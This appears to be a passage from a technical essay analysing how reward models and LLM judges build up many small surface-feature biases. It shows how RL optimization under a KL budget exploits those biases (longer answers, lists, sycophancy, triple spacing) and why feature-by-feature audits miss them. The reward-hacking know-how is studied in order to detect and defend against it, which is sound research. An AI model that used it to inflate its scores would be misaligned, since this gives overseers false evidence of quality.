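If the optimizer uses both nats on the bias term, it gains 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points. If it uses them on a single feature, it gains 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The larger gain requires moving each of the 400 features by only a tenth of a standard deviation. For a bullet-point count with a standard deviation of four, that is less than half a bullet per response.

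The gain of 8 points now looks hard to reach. Moving one independent feature by a full standard deviation takes half a nat of KL divergence, so moving all 400 takes 200 nats. A developer would need about 10⁸⁷ samples to achieve this by best-of-n selection.

With a KL budget, the number of features does not matter in itself. A judge with one surface feature of sensitivity 0.4 would also lose 0.8 points to an optimizer with 2 nats, but that sensitivity is eight times the audit's threshold. The same bias passes the audit when it is divided among 400 features. An even larger total bias could pass. If all 400 sensitivities were just under 0.05, the bias term would have a standard deviation of almost 0.05 × √400 = 1 point, about the same as that of quality.

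Developers normally optimize the whole score, and most of the resulting gain is real quality. The whole score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.16), or 1.08 points, so 2 nats of optimization raise it by 2.15 points. Gao and colleagues show that when a score is the sum of quality and independent normal noise, optimization divides the gain between them in proportion to their variances. Quality therefore gains about 1.86 points and the bias term 0.30. With an unbiased judge, quality would have gained 2.00 points, so the 400 biases reduce the quality gain by 0.14 points and inflate the score by 0.30 points.

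This damage is mild, and an additive model with fixed sensitivities cannot produce a worse kind. Gao and colleagues point out that if nothing else went wrong, true quality would never fall while the score rose. In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judgment, quality rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data. The additive model leaves out this kind of failure.

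The model also overestimates the judge at large budgets, because it includes true quality in the score without error. A real reward model learns about quality from a finite number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that with M comparisons the gain in quality cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger KL budget cannot raise quality past this bound, though it can still raise the score.

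The resulting rule, in which quality grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in tests on reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These models were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

### Correlation between features

Now give every pair of the 400 features a correlation of 0.01 and leave everything else as it was. The variance of the bias term becomes

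0.02² × (400 + 400 × 399 × 0.01) = 0.80

so its standard deviation rises from 0.4 to 0.89 points. Each correlation is tiny, but there are 79,800 pairs. Two nats spent on the bias term alone now gain 1.79 points instead of 0.8. Moving every feature by a full standard deviation costs 40 nats instead of 200.

The whole score changes more noticeably:

| 2 nats spent on the whole score | Independent features | Every pair correlated at 0.01 |
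|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 1.86 | 1.49 |
| Gain in the bias term | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Gain in the score | 2.15 | 2.68 |

A developer who watches only the score would think the second judge had produced the better model. Although each sensitivity is still 0.02, the correlation between score and quality on ordinary responses drops from 0.93 to 0.75. The developer could detect the harm from that drop, but only with a measure of true quality.

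A correlation this small could come from a single shared cause. Suppose responses vary in how polished their style is, and polish explains 1% of the variance in each feature. Any two features then have a correlation of 0.01. In the bias term, the independent parts of the features mostly cancel while the shared part adds up, so polish accounts for 80% of the bias term's variance. An optimizer would gain mostly by making responses more polished, which takes far less coordination than adjusting 400 separate features. The shared cause would be hard to detect from individual pairs of features, because an auditor needs about 40,000 responses to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero.

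In the result m = Σε/β, Σε lists each feature's covariance with the bias term, so each feature moves in proportion to that covariance rather than its own sensitivity. In the example, the covariance is 0.02 + 399 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.1, which is five times the sensitivity. A feature the judge doesn't respond to will also move if it is correlated with features the judge does respond to.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this for any distribution. When optimization is weak, the average of any property of the responses changes by approximately its covariance with the score, divided by β. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, whether the reward model scored agreement or correction higher predicted whether the model became more or less sycophantic.

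### Growth with the number of features

The limits differ most in how the gain grows with the number of judge features. The table keeps every sensitivity at 0.02 points and shows only the gain in the bias term when the optimizer maximizes only that term.

| Limit | 100 features | 400 features | 1,600 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation per feature | 2.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| Ten edits of one standard deviation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
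| 2 nats, independent features | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 nats, every pair correlated at 0.01 | 0.56 | 1.79 | 6.60 |

When a limit applies to each feature separately, as with pixels, the gain grows in proportion to n. A KL budget is shared between the features, so if they are independent, four times as many features only double the gain. If every pair of features has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the bias term approaches 0.02 × n√ρ once n is well above 1/ρ, and the gain is again nearly proportional to n. With ρ = 0.01, the shift from √n growth to nearly proportional growth comes at around 100 features.

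Developers who train with a KL penalty usually fix its coefficient β rather than the divergence, which makes the gain in the bias term grow in proportion to the number of features again, even when the features are independent. The best policy moves feature i by εᵢ/β, regardless of how many other features there are. For the judge with 400 independent features, a β of 0.54 gives a divergence of 2 nats when the optimizer raises the whole score. Doubling the number of features at that β raises the gain in the bias term from 0.30 to 0.59 points, while the divergence rises only from 2.0 to 2.3 nats. Capping the divergence at 2 nats instead would lower the second gain only to 0.56. In either case, most of the divergence comes from raising quality, so the surface features barely limit one another.

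### Rare features and heavy tails

The formula s√(2K) assumes a normal distribution. Single features are often far from normal, but a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normal whatever their individual distributions. The assumption therefore fits the bias term, which is such a sum, better than it fits any single feature.

The formula fails when a rare feature has a large effect. The judge that adds 0.5 points for a table had a sensitivity of only 0.02, because one answer in 600 had a table. A policy that always includes a table has a KL divergence of log 600, or 6.4 nats, and gains 0.5 points, but the formula would limit the gain to 0.07. Mroueh's ceiling still holds, because it uses the number that bounds the tails, which here is much larger than the standard deviation.

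Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if scores are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme scores are common enough under the reference policy, an optimizer can raise the average score by any amount with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Suppose one response in a million scores 1,000 points above average. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand raises the average by about 1 point, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. If those scores come from errors in the judge, quality need not improve at all.

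Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling. Its scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that the scores have light tails, at least for that judge and language model, though light-tailed scores do not strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

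### Obstacles to moving features together

An optimizer may not be able to move many features together, because surface features constrain one another. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of exclamation marks, whose number cannot exceed the length of the response. The sum of the absolute sensitivities does not account for these constraints, so it is only an upper bound. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar overestimate for image classifiers with several classes, where a single change to the image usually cannot align with every class's weights.

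The KL formula accounts for these constraints to the extent that they show up as correlations, and they can remove the gain entirely. Suppose the 400 features are the shares of a text's words that fall into 400 categories. The shares must add up to one, so raising some lowers others. If the judge responds equally to all of them and they vary equally, the bias term never changes, and an optimizer gains nothing. The average correlation between pairs in this case is only −0.0025, whereas an average of 0.01 would more than double the bias term's standard deviation compared with uncorrelated features. Looking at a few pairs would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

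Optimization may not change some features at all. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a property a response either has or lacks, the change under optimization is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference policy's responses that have it. A formatting habit that the reference policy never produces therefore stays absent, however much the judge would reward it. So the relevant n is the number of features that vary between the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

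A judge may reward bullet points and penalise exclamation marks, so that adding more of both gains nothing. These opposing signs are an obstacle only when the features are correlated, because otherwise the optimizer can add bullets and remove exclamation marks. If half of the 400 sensitivities were −0.02 and every pair of features still had a correlation of 0.01, the shared variation would cancel and the standard deviation of the bias term would return to 0.4 points.

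The size of the sum depends on whether the contributions εᵢfᵢ rise and fall together, and in practice some move in opposite directions. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A judge that rewards both length and agreement therefore has two biases that partly offset each other. If two such features had a correlation of −0.5 and each had a sensitivity of 0.02, their combined contribution would have a standard deviation of 0.02 points, the same as either one alone.

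One objection is that the judge's response may saturate, so that a tenth bullet point adds less to the score than the second did. Saturation limits an optimizer that concentrates on one feature much more than one that uses many. Suppose the judge ignores any increase in a feature beyond one standard deviation above its original average. Spending 2 nats on a single feature moves the feature's average by two standard deviations, well past the judge's limit, which halves the optimizer's gain from 0.04 to 0.02 points. Spreading the 2 nats over 400 features moves each average by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the limit reduces the gain from 0.80 to 0.66 points.

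## Why a trained judge has many small sensitivities

The second premise of the argument is that a judge has many small but nonzero sensitivities. Training can produce them in at least three ways. A finite set of comparisons leaves some error in every coefficient. Some surface features help predict which response people prefer. And a network that stores many features in few dimensions cannot keep them fully separate. Evidence for the first two comes from statistics, preference data and reward models, and for the third from toy networks and image classifiers.

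### Errors from a finite set of comparisons

Suppose a reward model is a plain weighted sum of d features, and a developer fits the weights to N human comparisons. For each pair of responses, let xᵢ be the difference between them in feature i, scaled to have a variance of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting the weights is a logistic regression on these differences. By the textbook rule, the variance of an estimated coefficient is one divided by the information that the data hold about it. Each comparison contributes p(1 − p)xᵢ², where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. If most comparisons are close to even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, and xᵢ² averages 1, so N comparisons contribute N/4 in total. The variance is then 4/N, and the typical error in each coefficient is

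2/√N

With 40,000 comparisons, that is 0.01. A dataset of this size is realistic, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators.

An error of 0.01 is well below an audit threshold of 0.05, but every feature has an error of this size. With 2,500 uncorrelated features, the vector of errors has a length of 0.01 × √2,500 = 0.5. The errors therefore typically shift the score difference between an ordinary pair of responses by half a point, enough to change a 50% chance of winning to 62%. Their combined effect on the score of a single response has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2, or 0.35 points, so an optimizer that used 2 nats solely to exploit them could gain about 0.7 points.

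Correlated features make the individual coefficients less certain but don't change the typical error on a pair. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove a general bound on this error that grows with √(d/N). They assume a fixed list of features and fit only the last layer. Real reward models usually adjust the lower layers too, so the figure of 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular judge. But 2,500 features is a modest choice, since the last hidden state of Llama 3 8B, a common starting point for reward models, has 4,096 numbers.

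The textbook rule can also underestimate the error. In a simulation with 4,000 observations and 800 features in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018), the coefficients had an actual error of 4.75/√N, while the rule predicted 2.66/√N (more than 2/√N because many outcomes had probabilities far from 50%). Standard significance tests flagged 10.8% of the features that had no effect, instead of the intended 5%. The distortion would be smaller in the example, which has 16 comparisons per feature rather than five.

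A second set of human data of the same size would not show which of the judge's small coefficients are mistakes. An auditor can measure each coefficient as precisely as they like by having the judge score more responses. To tell whether it is a mistake, they also need to know how much people care about the feature, and an estimate of that from 40,000 new comparisons has its own error of 0.01. Reliably picking out mistakes of 0.01 among 2,500 features would take about a million comparisons. The 40,000 new comparisons could still show that the judge has errors somewhere, because the squared gaps between its coefficients and the new estimates would add up to about twice what sampling error in the new data alone would produce.

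Optimization can make such errors matter more than their average size suggests. Zhu and colleagues construct a case where always picking the response with the highest estimated score falls at least 0.1 short of the best available quality on average, no matter how many comparisons the estimate uses. A pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of kinds of response that are rare in the data, avoids this failure.

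Real reward models show a similar pattern. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The runs differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 models with 3 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. All the models for a task learned from the same comparisons, so this disagreement isn't strictly sampling error, but it shows that those comparisons leave much of a judge's scoring undetermined. Averaging five models from different pretraining runs raised the win rate of the selected summaries over the unselected ones from 85.3% to 90%, which is expected if some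 of the models' errors are independent.

### Features that go along with quality

Averaging models cannot remove a sensitivity that they all learn from the data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting, that only correlate with preferences. A trained judge predicts preferences better by using both, because it never measures quality perfectly.

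Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's reading of the content equals quality plus an error with the same variance. Suppose also that 400 surface features each have a correlation of 0.05 with quality and are otherwise independent. The reading alone explains half of the variance in quality. The best prediction from the reading and the surface features together explains two thirds, and it gives each feature a weight of about 0.017. All 400 features therefore pass an audit with a threshold of 0.05, but their weights add up to 6.7. If the judge could read quality without error, the best weight on every surface feature would be zero.

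These weights are correct as long as better writers keep using more of the features, but they become mistakes when an optimizer adds the features without improving the content. They are similar to the non-robust features that image classifiers learn.

Human votes reflect many cues of this kind. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to votes between pairs of anonymous chatbots. It added four style features, scaled to make their coefficients comparable.

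| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 |

A one-unit lead in length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, and the same lead in bold type raises it to 50.5%. A reward model that reproduced these votes would have one large sensitivity and three below 0.05. The coefficient for lists more than triples when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Length may also be a proxy for something else. LMSYS gives the example that a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, and notes that its data cannot separate the two effects.

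There are many possible cues. Arena's follow-up, *Sentiment Control*, added emoji counts and tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though the better answers may have been more cheerful. Developers sometimes ask for a surface feature. Wang and colleagues told annotators to check whether code had enough comments to be readable. If a reward model trained on their data scores commented code higher, some of that preference is intended, but the labels do not show how much.

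The data would be more informative if they included equally good responses that differ in form. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), earlier work traces reliance on a spurious feature to two properties of the training pairs: the feature differs on average between preferred and rejected responses, and it correlates with real quality. Training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, reduces this reliance. Wang and colleagues include ties in their dataset but leave them out when they train reward models. A small imbalance may be enough to create a bias. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data produces a significant format bias.

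More comparisons of the same kind shrink estimation error but do not solve this problem. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased comparisons from 200 to 2,000 in a robotics task. Standard methods improved slightly and then stopped improving, which the paper attributes to their growing reliance on spurious features. Benchmarks may not reveal the problem, because they can contain the same cues. In *UNMASK* (2026), an automated search of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, found that Markdown headers helped predict the preferred answer on factual questions.

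Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all their reward models shared. When they trained a language model against an average of five reward models for summaries, the summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. In a dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so a simple correlation in the data does not explain the increase. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

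It is less clear that there are many small sensitivities. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) summarised each of seven preference datasets with just 32 features, of which about four were active on a typical pair. On average, these features captured 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, and allowing more features hardly helped. Some effects were large. In Chatbot Arena votes, Markdown formatting raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31.

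This suggests that a few strong preferences account for most of what a reward model learns about subjective questions, the only kind Movva and colleagues studied. It doesn't rule out a large sum of small sensitivities. In the earlier example with 400 sensitivities of 0.02, the bias term accounts for only 14% of the variance in the score, which could easily fit in the unexplained third. Movva and colleagues also find that preferences conflict across datasets. For instance, Reddit users prefer informal answers, while annotators of two other datasets prefer the opposite. A judge trained on a mixture could end up with a small sensitivity because two larger ones nearly cancel.

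### Overlapping directions inside a network

Superposition could create small sensitivities even to features that are unrelated to quality. Inside a network, a feature is often a direction in the space of hidden states, and the hidden state is roughly a sum of these directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with a length of 1, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. These features can be anything the network has computed about a text, from its language to its politeness. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain, a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap. Reading out feature j then gives

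vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The second term is interference. A reward model's last layer also projects the hidden state onto one direction, w, so each feature adds aᵢ(vᵢ · w) to the score. Any feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to w affects the score.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose 64 unrelated features are active at full strength on an ordinary text. If the signs of their overlaps with the intended feature are random, the total interference is typically √64 × 1/64, or about 0.13. If someone could choose a text on which all 64 overlaps had the same sign, the interference would be 64 × 1/64 = 1, as much as the intended feature contributes at full strength.

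Gorton and Lewis argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that attacks on networks use this sum. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and small changes to the input did more damage. The one exception was a temporary drop in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and also reduced superposition. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the network trained without it as in the network trained with it.

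Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions. They found indirect signs of less superposition in the adversarially trained ones. They also counted active features in the network's last stage. A multi-step attack increased the count from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, increased it by only 2%, so not every attack activates many more features.

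Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the overlap formula more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Their toy networks had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence, after squeezing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The formula predicts the most damaging change to the input. An attack algorithm found changes that had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with that prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match and random changes scored 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

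The same study may help explain why separately trained models share weaknesses. An attack designed for one network worked on another only 5% of the time when the input features were independent, but 98% of the time when they were strongly correlated. In the correlated case, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way.

The effect was weaker in larger image models with more dimensions available. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers that sorted pictures into ten classes. They then compared the overlaps between class directions with an attack's effects on the classes it did not target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79, because the network then used fewer dimensions. Such penalties are a standard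 way to limit estimation error, so reducing one source of small sensitivities might increase another.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable to adversarial inputs, but they have not shown that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the main cause but acknowledge that they cannot measure how much of the vulnerability it causes in real models. Neither group tested a reward model. Because reward models start out as language models, which probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, some interference in their scores is likely, but its size is unknown.

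### What sparse autoencoders found in a preference model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use it to estimate which features a model has stored. *SAFER* (2025) uses one to find safety-related features in a reward model, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into the reward model so that researchers can trace each score to a few features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses the method to look for unknown influences on the verdicts of prompted language models.

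The most detailed look at surface features is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, which studies a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another name for a reward model). It trained autoencoders on six layers, with 32,000 features each in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. It then used a linear approximation to estimate every feature's effect on the 2,000 pairs of responses with the largest score differences. To measure the actual effects, it removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time.

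Several of the strongest features were superficial. The preference model penalised parts of web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know". It rewarded exchanges of thanks, and it rewarded an assistant for saying it had made a mistake, even when its original answer was correct. Removing the feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02.

The training data explain some of this. A reader of the study counted phrases in the roughly 160,000 comparisons that the model's training data came from. Only the rejected response contained a web address in 940 pairs, and only the preferred one did in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. That phrase lowers a response's odds of winning by about 28%, but so few pairs contain it that its coefficient per standard deviation is only about 0.017. An audit would miss it for the same reason it would miss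 the rare tables in the earlier example.

These results confirm that a preference model can respond to superficial features, but they reveal little about how many small responses it has. The search targeted the largest effects, and according to the study, most features did not matter for the score. The model was also fairly weak and trained on inconsistent data.

But the features it found did not explain the whole effect. Removing the five strongest web-address features together did not eliminate the penalty for web addresses, and removing the features for thanks did not fully cancel the reward for politeness. The rest may come from many smaller features the search missed, or from information the autoencoders did not capture.

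## Why checking one feature at a time can miss the total

A bias audit that tests features one by one can pass a judge with a large total bias if its threshold is too loose for the number of features, if it has too little data to detect weak effects, or if its list leaves out features that matter. Unlimited queries to a reward model make weak effects much easier to detect, but they do not fix a loose threshold or an incomplete list.

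### How strict a threshold has to be

Suppose an audit proves that each of n sensitivities is at most τ in size. The sum of their sizes can still be as large as nτ. If the features are independent, the standard deviation of the bias term can be as large as τ√n, because its variance is the sum of n squared sensitivities. For 400 features and a threshold of 0.05, the sum can reach 20 points and the standard deviation can reach 1 point, which equals the standard deviation of quality in the earlier example.

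To guarantee a small total, an auditor has to start with the largest acceptable gain and work back to a threshold for each feature. Suppose an optimizer must not gain more than 0.1 points from the bias term. With 2 nats, the gain is at most twice the bias term's standard deviation, so the standard deviation can be at most 0.05 points. If the features are independent, each sensitivity must then be below 0.05/√n. The table shows the loosest threshold that guarantees this under three of the earlier limits.

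| Limit on the optimizer | 100 features | 400 features | 1,600 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation per feature | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00006 |
| 2 nats, independent features | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 |
| 2 nats, every pair correlated at 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 |

For 400 features, a threshold of 0.05 is 20 times too loose if the features are independent and the optimizer has 2 nats, and 200 times too loose if the optimizer can move every feature by a standard deviation. An auditor who does not know how the features are correlated has to allow for the worst case, in which all their contributions rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the bias term can then reach nτ, and the threshold for 2 nats drops to 0.05/400, or 0.000125.

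Stricter thresholds also require far more data. Suppose the auditor edits one feature at a time, and the change in score varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After N edited responses, the standard error of the average change is 0.5/√N. To show that a harmless feature's effect is below 0.05 points, the auditor needs a standard error of about half that, which takes 400 edited responses. A threshold of 0.0025 takes 160,000 per feature, or 64 million for all 400 features. Because the threshold has to shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of features, the total number of edits grows as n².

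These are worst-case limits, and the actual total may be far smaller. A judge with 400 sensitivities just under the threshold and a judge with none would both pass. The auditor's estimates could help tell the two judges apart, but only if the auditor combines the estimates instead of reducing each one to a pass or a fail.

### Testing for many weak effects

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any of the true sensitivities differ from zero, and divides each estimated sensitivity by its standard error. Each result is then the true sensitivity, measured in standard errors, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

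An auditor can test every feature separately. With 400 tests at the usual 5% level, about 20 harmless features would look significant by chance, so auditors normally apply a correction. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature counts as significant only if its estimate is more than 3.84 standard errors from zero. Statisticians call this the max test because the audit raises an alarm only if the largest estimate passes that threshold.

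The alternative is to square all 400 results and add up the squares. If no feature has any effect, the sum is 400 on average, with a standard deviation of 28, and it exceeds 448 only 5% of the time. This is the idea behind the analysis of variance, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s for agricultural trials.

Suppose an auditor tests the judge with 400 sensitivities of 0.02 by editing 156 fresh responses for each feature. The standard error is 0.5/√156, or 0.04, so every true effect is half a standard error. A single feature has only a 0.04% chance of passing the corrected threshold, and the chance that at least one of the 400 passes is about 16%. In the sum of squares, each feature contributes 1.25 on average, instead of the 1 expected without bias. The sum is therefore about 500, and it exceeds the threshold of 448 about 94% of the time. The max test would need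 nearly eight times as many edited responses to detect the bias that often.

The advantage reverses when the bias is concentrated in one feature. The table compares this judge with one that has a single real sensitivity, of five standard errors. The last column is for an auditor who runs both tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

| Real effects among 400 features | Max test | Sum of squares | Both tests |
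|---|---|---|---|
| 400 effects of half a standard error | 16% | 94% | 90% |
| One effect of five standard errors | 88% | 22% | 85% |

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives*, prove that this pattern is general. Let p be the number of features, S the number with real effects, and A the size of each real effect in standard errors. The performance of the sum of squares depends on the ratio

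A²S/√p

which is 5 in the first row of the table and 1.25 in the second. When S is larger than about √p, no test can do much better. If the ratio shrinks towards zero as p grows, every test becomes as unreliable as a coin toss, and if the ratio grows without limit, the sum of squares almost always detects the effects. For 400 features, √p is 20.

The max test needs individual effects of roughly √(2 log p) standard errors, or about 3.5 for 400 features. It is the best choice when fewer than about p^¼ effects are real, which is 4 or 5 out of 400. Between these ranges, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend higher criticism, which counts how many estimates exceed each of several thresholds and compares those counts with the numbers expected by chance. In the example with 400 weak effects, about 32 features would look significant at the uncorrected 5% level, compared with 20 expected by chance.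 These boundaries come from theory for very large p, so they are only a rough guide for 400 features.

The result also assumes that all real effects are the same size. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, let the sizes vary and find that the max test then looks much better. If large effects are at least as common as a normal distribution would imply, the max test is as good as any other whenever fewer than about √p effects are real. It also tolerates correlated estimates, whereas higher criticism can raise far too many false alarms under even slight correlation. But in simulations with 50,000 features, the sum of squares was the most powerful test when about 1,900 or more had real effects. Li and Fithian suggest running both tests, as in the last column of the table. That seems sensible for a judge, since the evidence on preference data suggests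 a few strong preferences but doesn't establish how many weak ones there are.

Neither the sum of squares nor higher criticism identifies the features responsible, so neither is much help to a developer who wants to remove particular biases. But the sum of squares can estimate the total. In the example, the squared estimates add up to about 0.80 squared points. Sampling error accounts for 400 × 0.04², or 0.64. The remaining 0.16 is the variance of the bias term, so its standard deviation is 0.4 points. An estimate of that standard deviation from a single audit of this size would fall roughly between 0.2 and 0.5 points. This is imprecise, but it is still useful because the standard deviation determines how much an optimizer can gain under a KL budget.

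The connection also holds for correlated features if the auditor uses a regression. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the power of the joint test depends on the overall size of the fitted effect, which for an audit is the number of responses times the variance of the bias term. When a shared cause such as polish makes small biases add up, they become more exploitable and easier to detect. Biases that cancel one another are harder to detect, but an optimizer with a KL budget gains little from them. The proof that no other test does much better applies only when most pairs of features are weakly correlated.

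### Features that nobody listed

An auditor cannot add up the effects of features they did not measure. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) therefore had language models search for biases without a fixed list. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For each of 20 topics, a language model read sampled answers with their scores and suggested attributes that high-scoring answers shared. Another model rewrote answers to add each attribute while changing as little else as possible.

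An attribute counted as a bias if the reward model scored the rewritten answers higher on average while Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgment, preferred the originals. The search kept the attributes that best met both conditions, generated variations on them, and repeated this for five rounds.

The strangest result was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search found this on questions about politics, after detecting a typo in one sampled answer. The reward model lowered the score by 0.40 for spelling errors and by 0.76 for doubled words, but raised it by 0.91 for extra spacing and by 0.41 for triple spacing. Claude chose the triple-spaced answers only 3% of the time.

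None of the ordinary answers that Wang and colleagues checked had triple spaces, so a regression on those answers could not have found this bias. The definition of sensitivity also fails here, because a feature that never varies has a standard deviation of zero. A language model in training might never start using triple spaces either. Wang and colleagues note that some of the biases they found may be very far from anything the reference policy writes. Such a bias matters more when people can edit a text before the judge scores it.

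An audit can also miss a bias toward a feature on its checklist by averaging over too many kinds of prompt. On a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favored only one of seven formatting features, bold type. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. An auditor who used only the broad mixture would have missed the bias toward lists, and an optimizer could still have exploited it on requests for instructions.

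An auditor can also describe a bias too narrowly. For questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model favored a short quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference and tested answers with specific, made-up details about the event. The reward model scored these 2.52 points higher on average, although Claude preferred them only 16% of the time. Made-up details are a fault of content, but an auditor could describe a bias toward surface features too narrowly as well. For example, a preference for one emoji may be a small part of a preference for cheerful decoration.

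The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 replicated on new prompts. Wang and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which they accept may be too conservative, but they consider false positives the greater problem. This choice is reasonable for finding biases worth naming, but hundreds of weak sensitivities would barely show up in the results, because each round selects for strong candidates and the correction removes most of the weak ones that remain.

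To see what the search might miss, they planted known biases, such as a preference for answers that begin with "Sure". The first step often suggested the right attribute even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted effect. It did worse when the attribute was very rare or nearly universal in the sampled answers. They conclude that the search probably missed no obvious, widespread bias, but that it did not find everything.

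In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on seven prompted language-model judges, starting from seven known biases. A larger model rewrote wrong answers to add a bias, the judge explained its mistaken verdicts, and the larger model looked for new biases in those explanations. To check each new bias, the researchers applied it to the wrong answer in each of 620 test pairs and measured the judge's error rate. The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases per judge.

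These counts depend heavily on the amount of data. In a single round on a quarter of another dataset, the search found 11 to 14 biases in each of three judges, compared with 21 to 27 on the full dataset of about 9,000 pairs. A judge with few known biases may therefore have others that a search on more data would find.

However, the bias counts don't reliably measure how many separate sensitivities a judge has. Lai and colleagues accepted a bias if it raised the error rate at all, without a significance test. For the judge Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" raised the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, which is two or three pairs out of 620. Many of the named biases, such as "elaboration bias", "explanation bias" and "length bias", also overlap. The increases for all 14 of this judge's biases add up to 84 points, which would take its error rate from 37% to an impossible 121%. Adding up the effects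 of named biases can therefore overstate the total, even though testing features separately can understate it.

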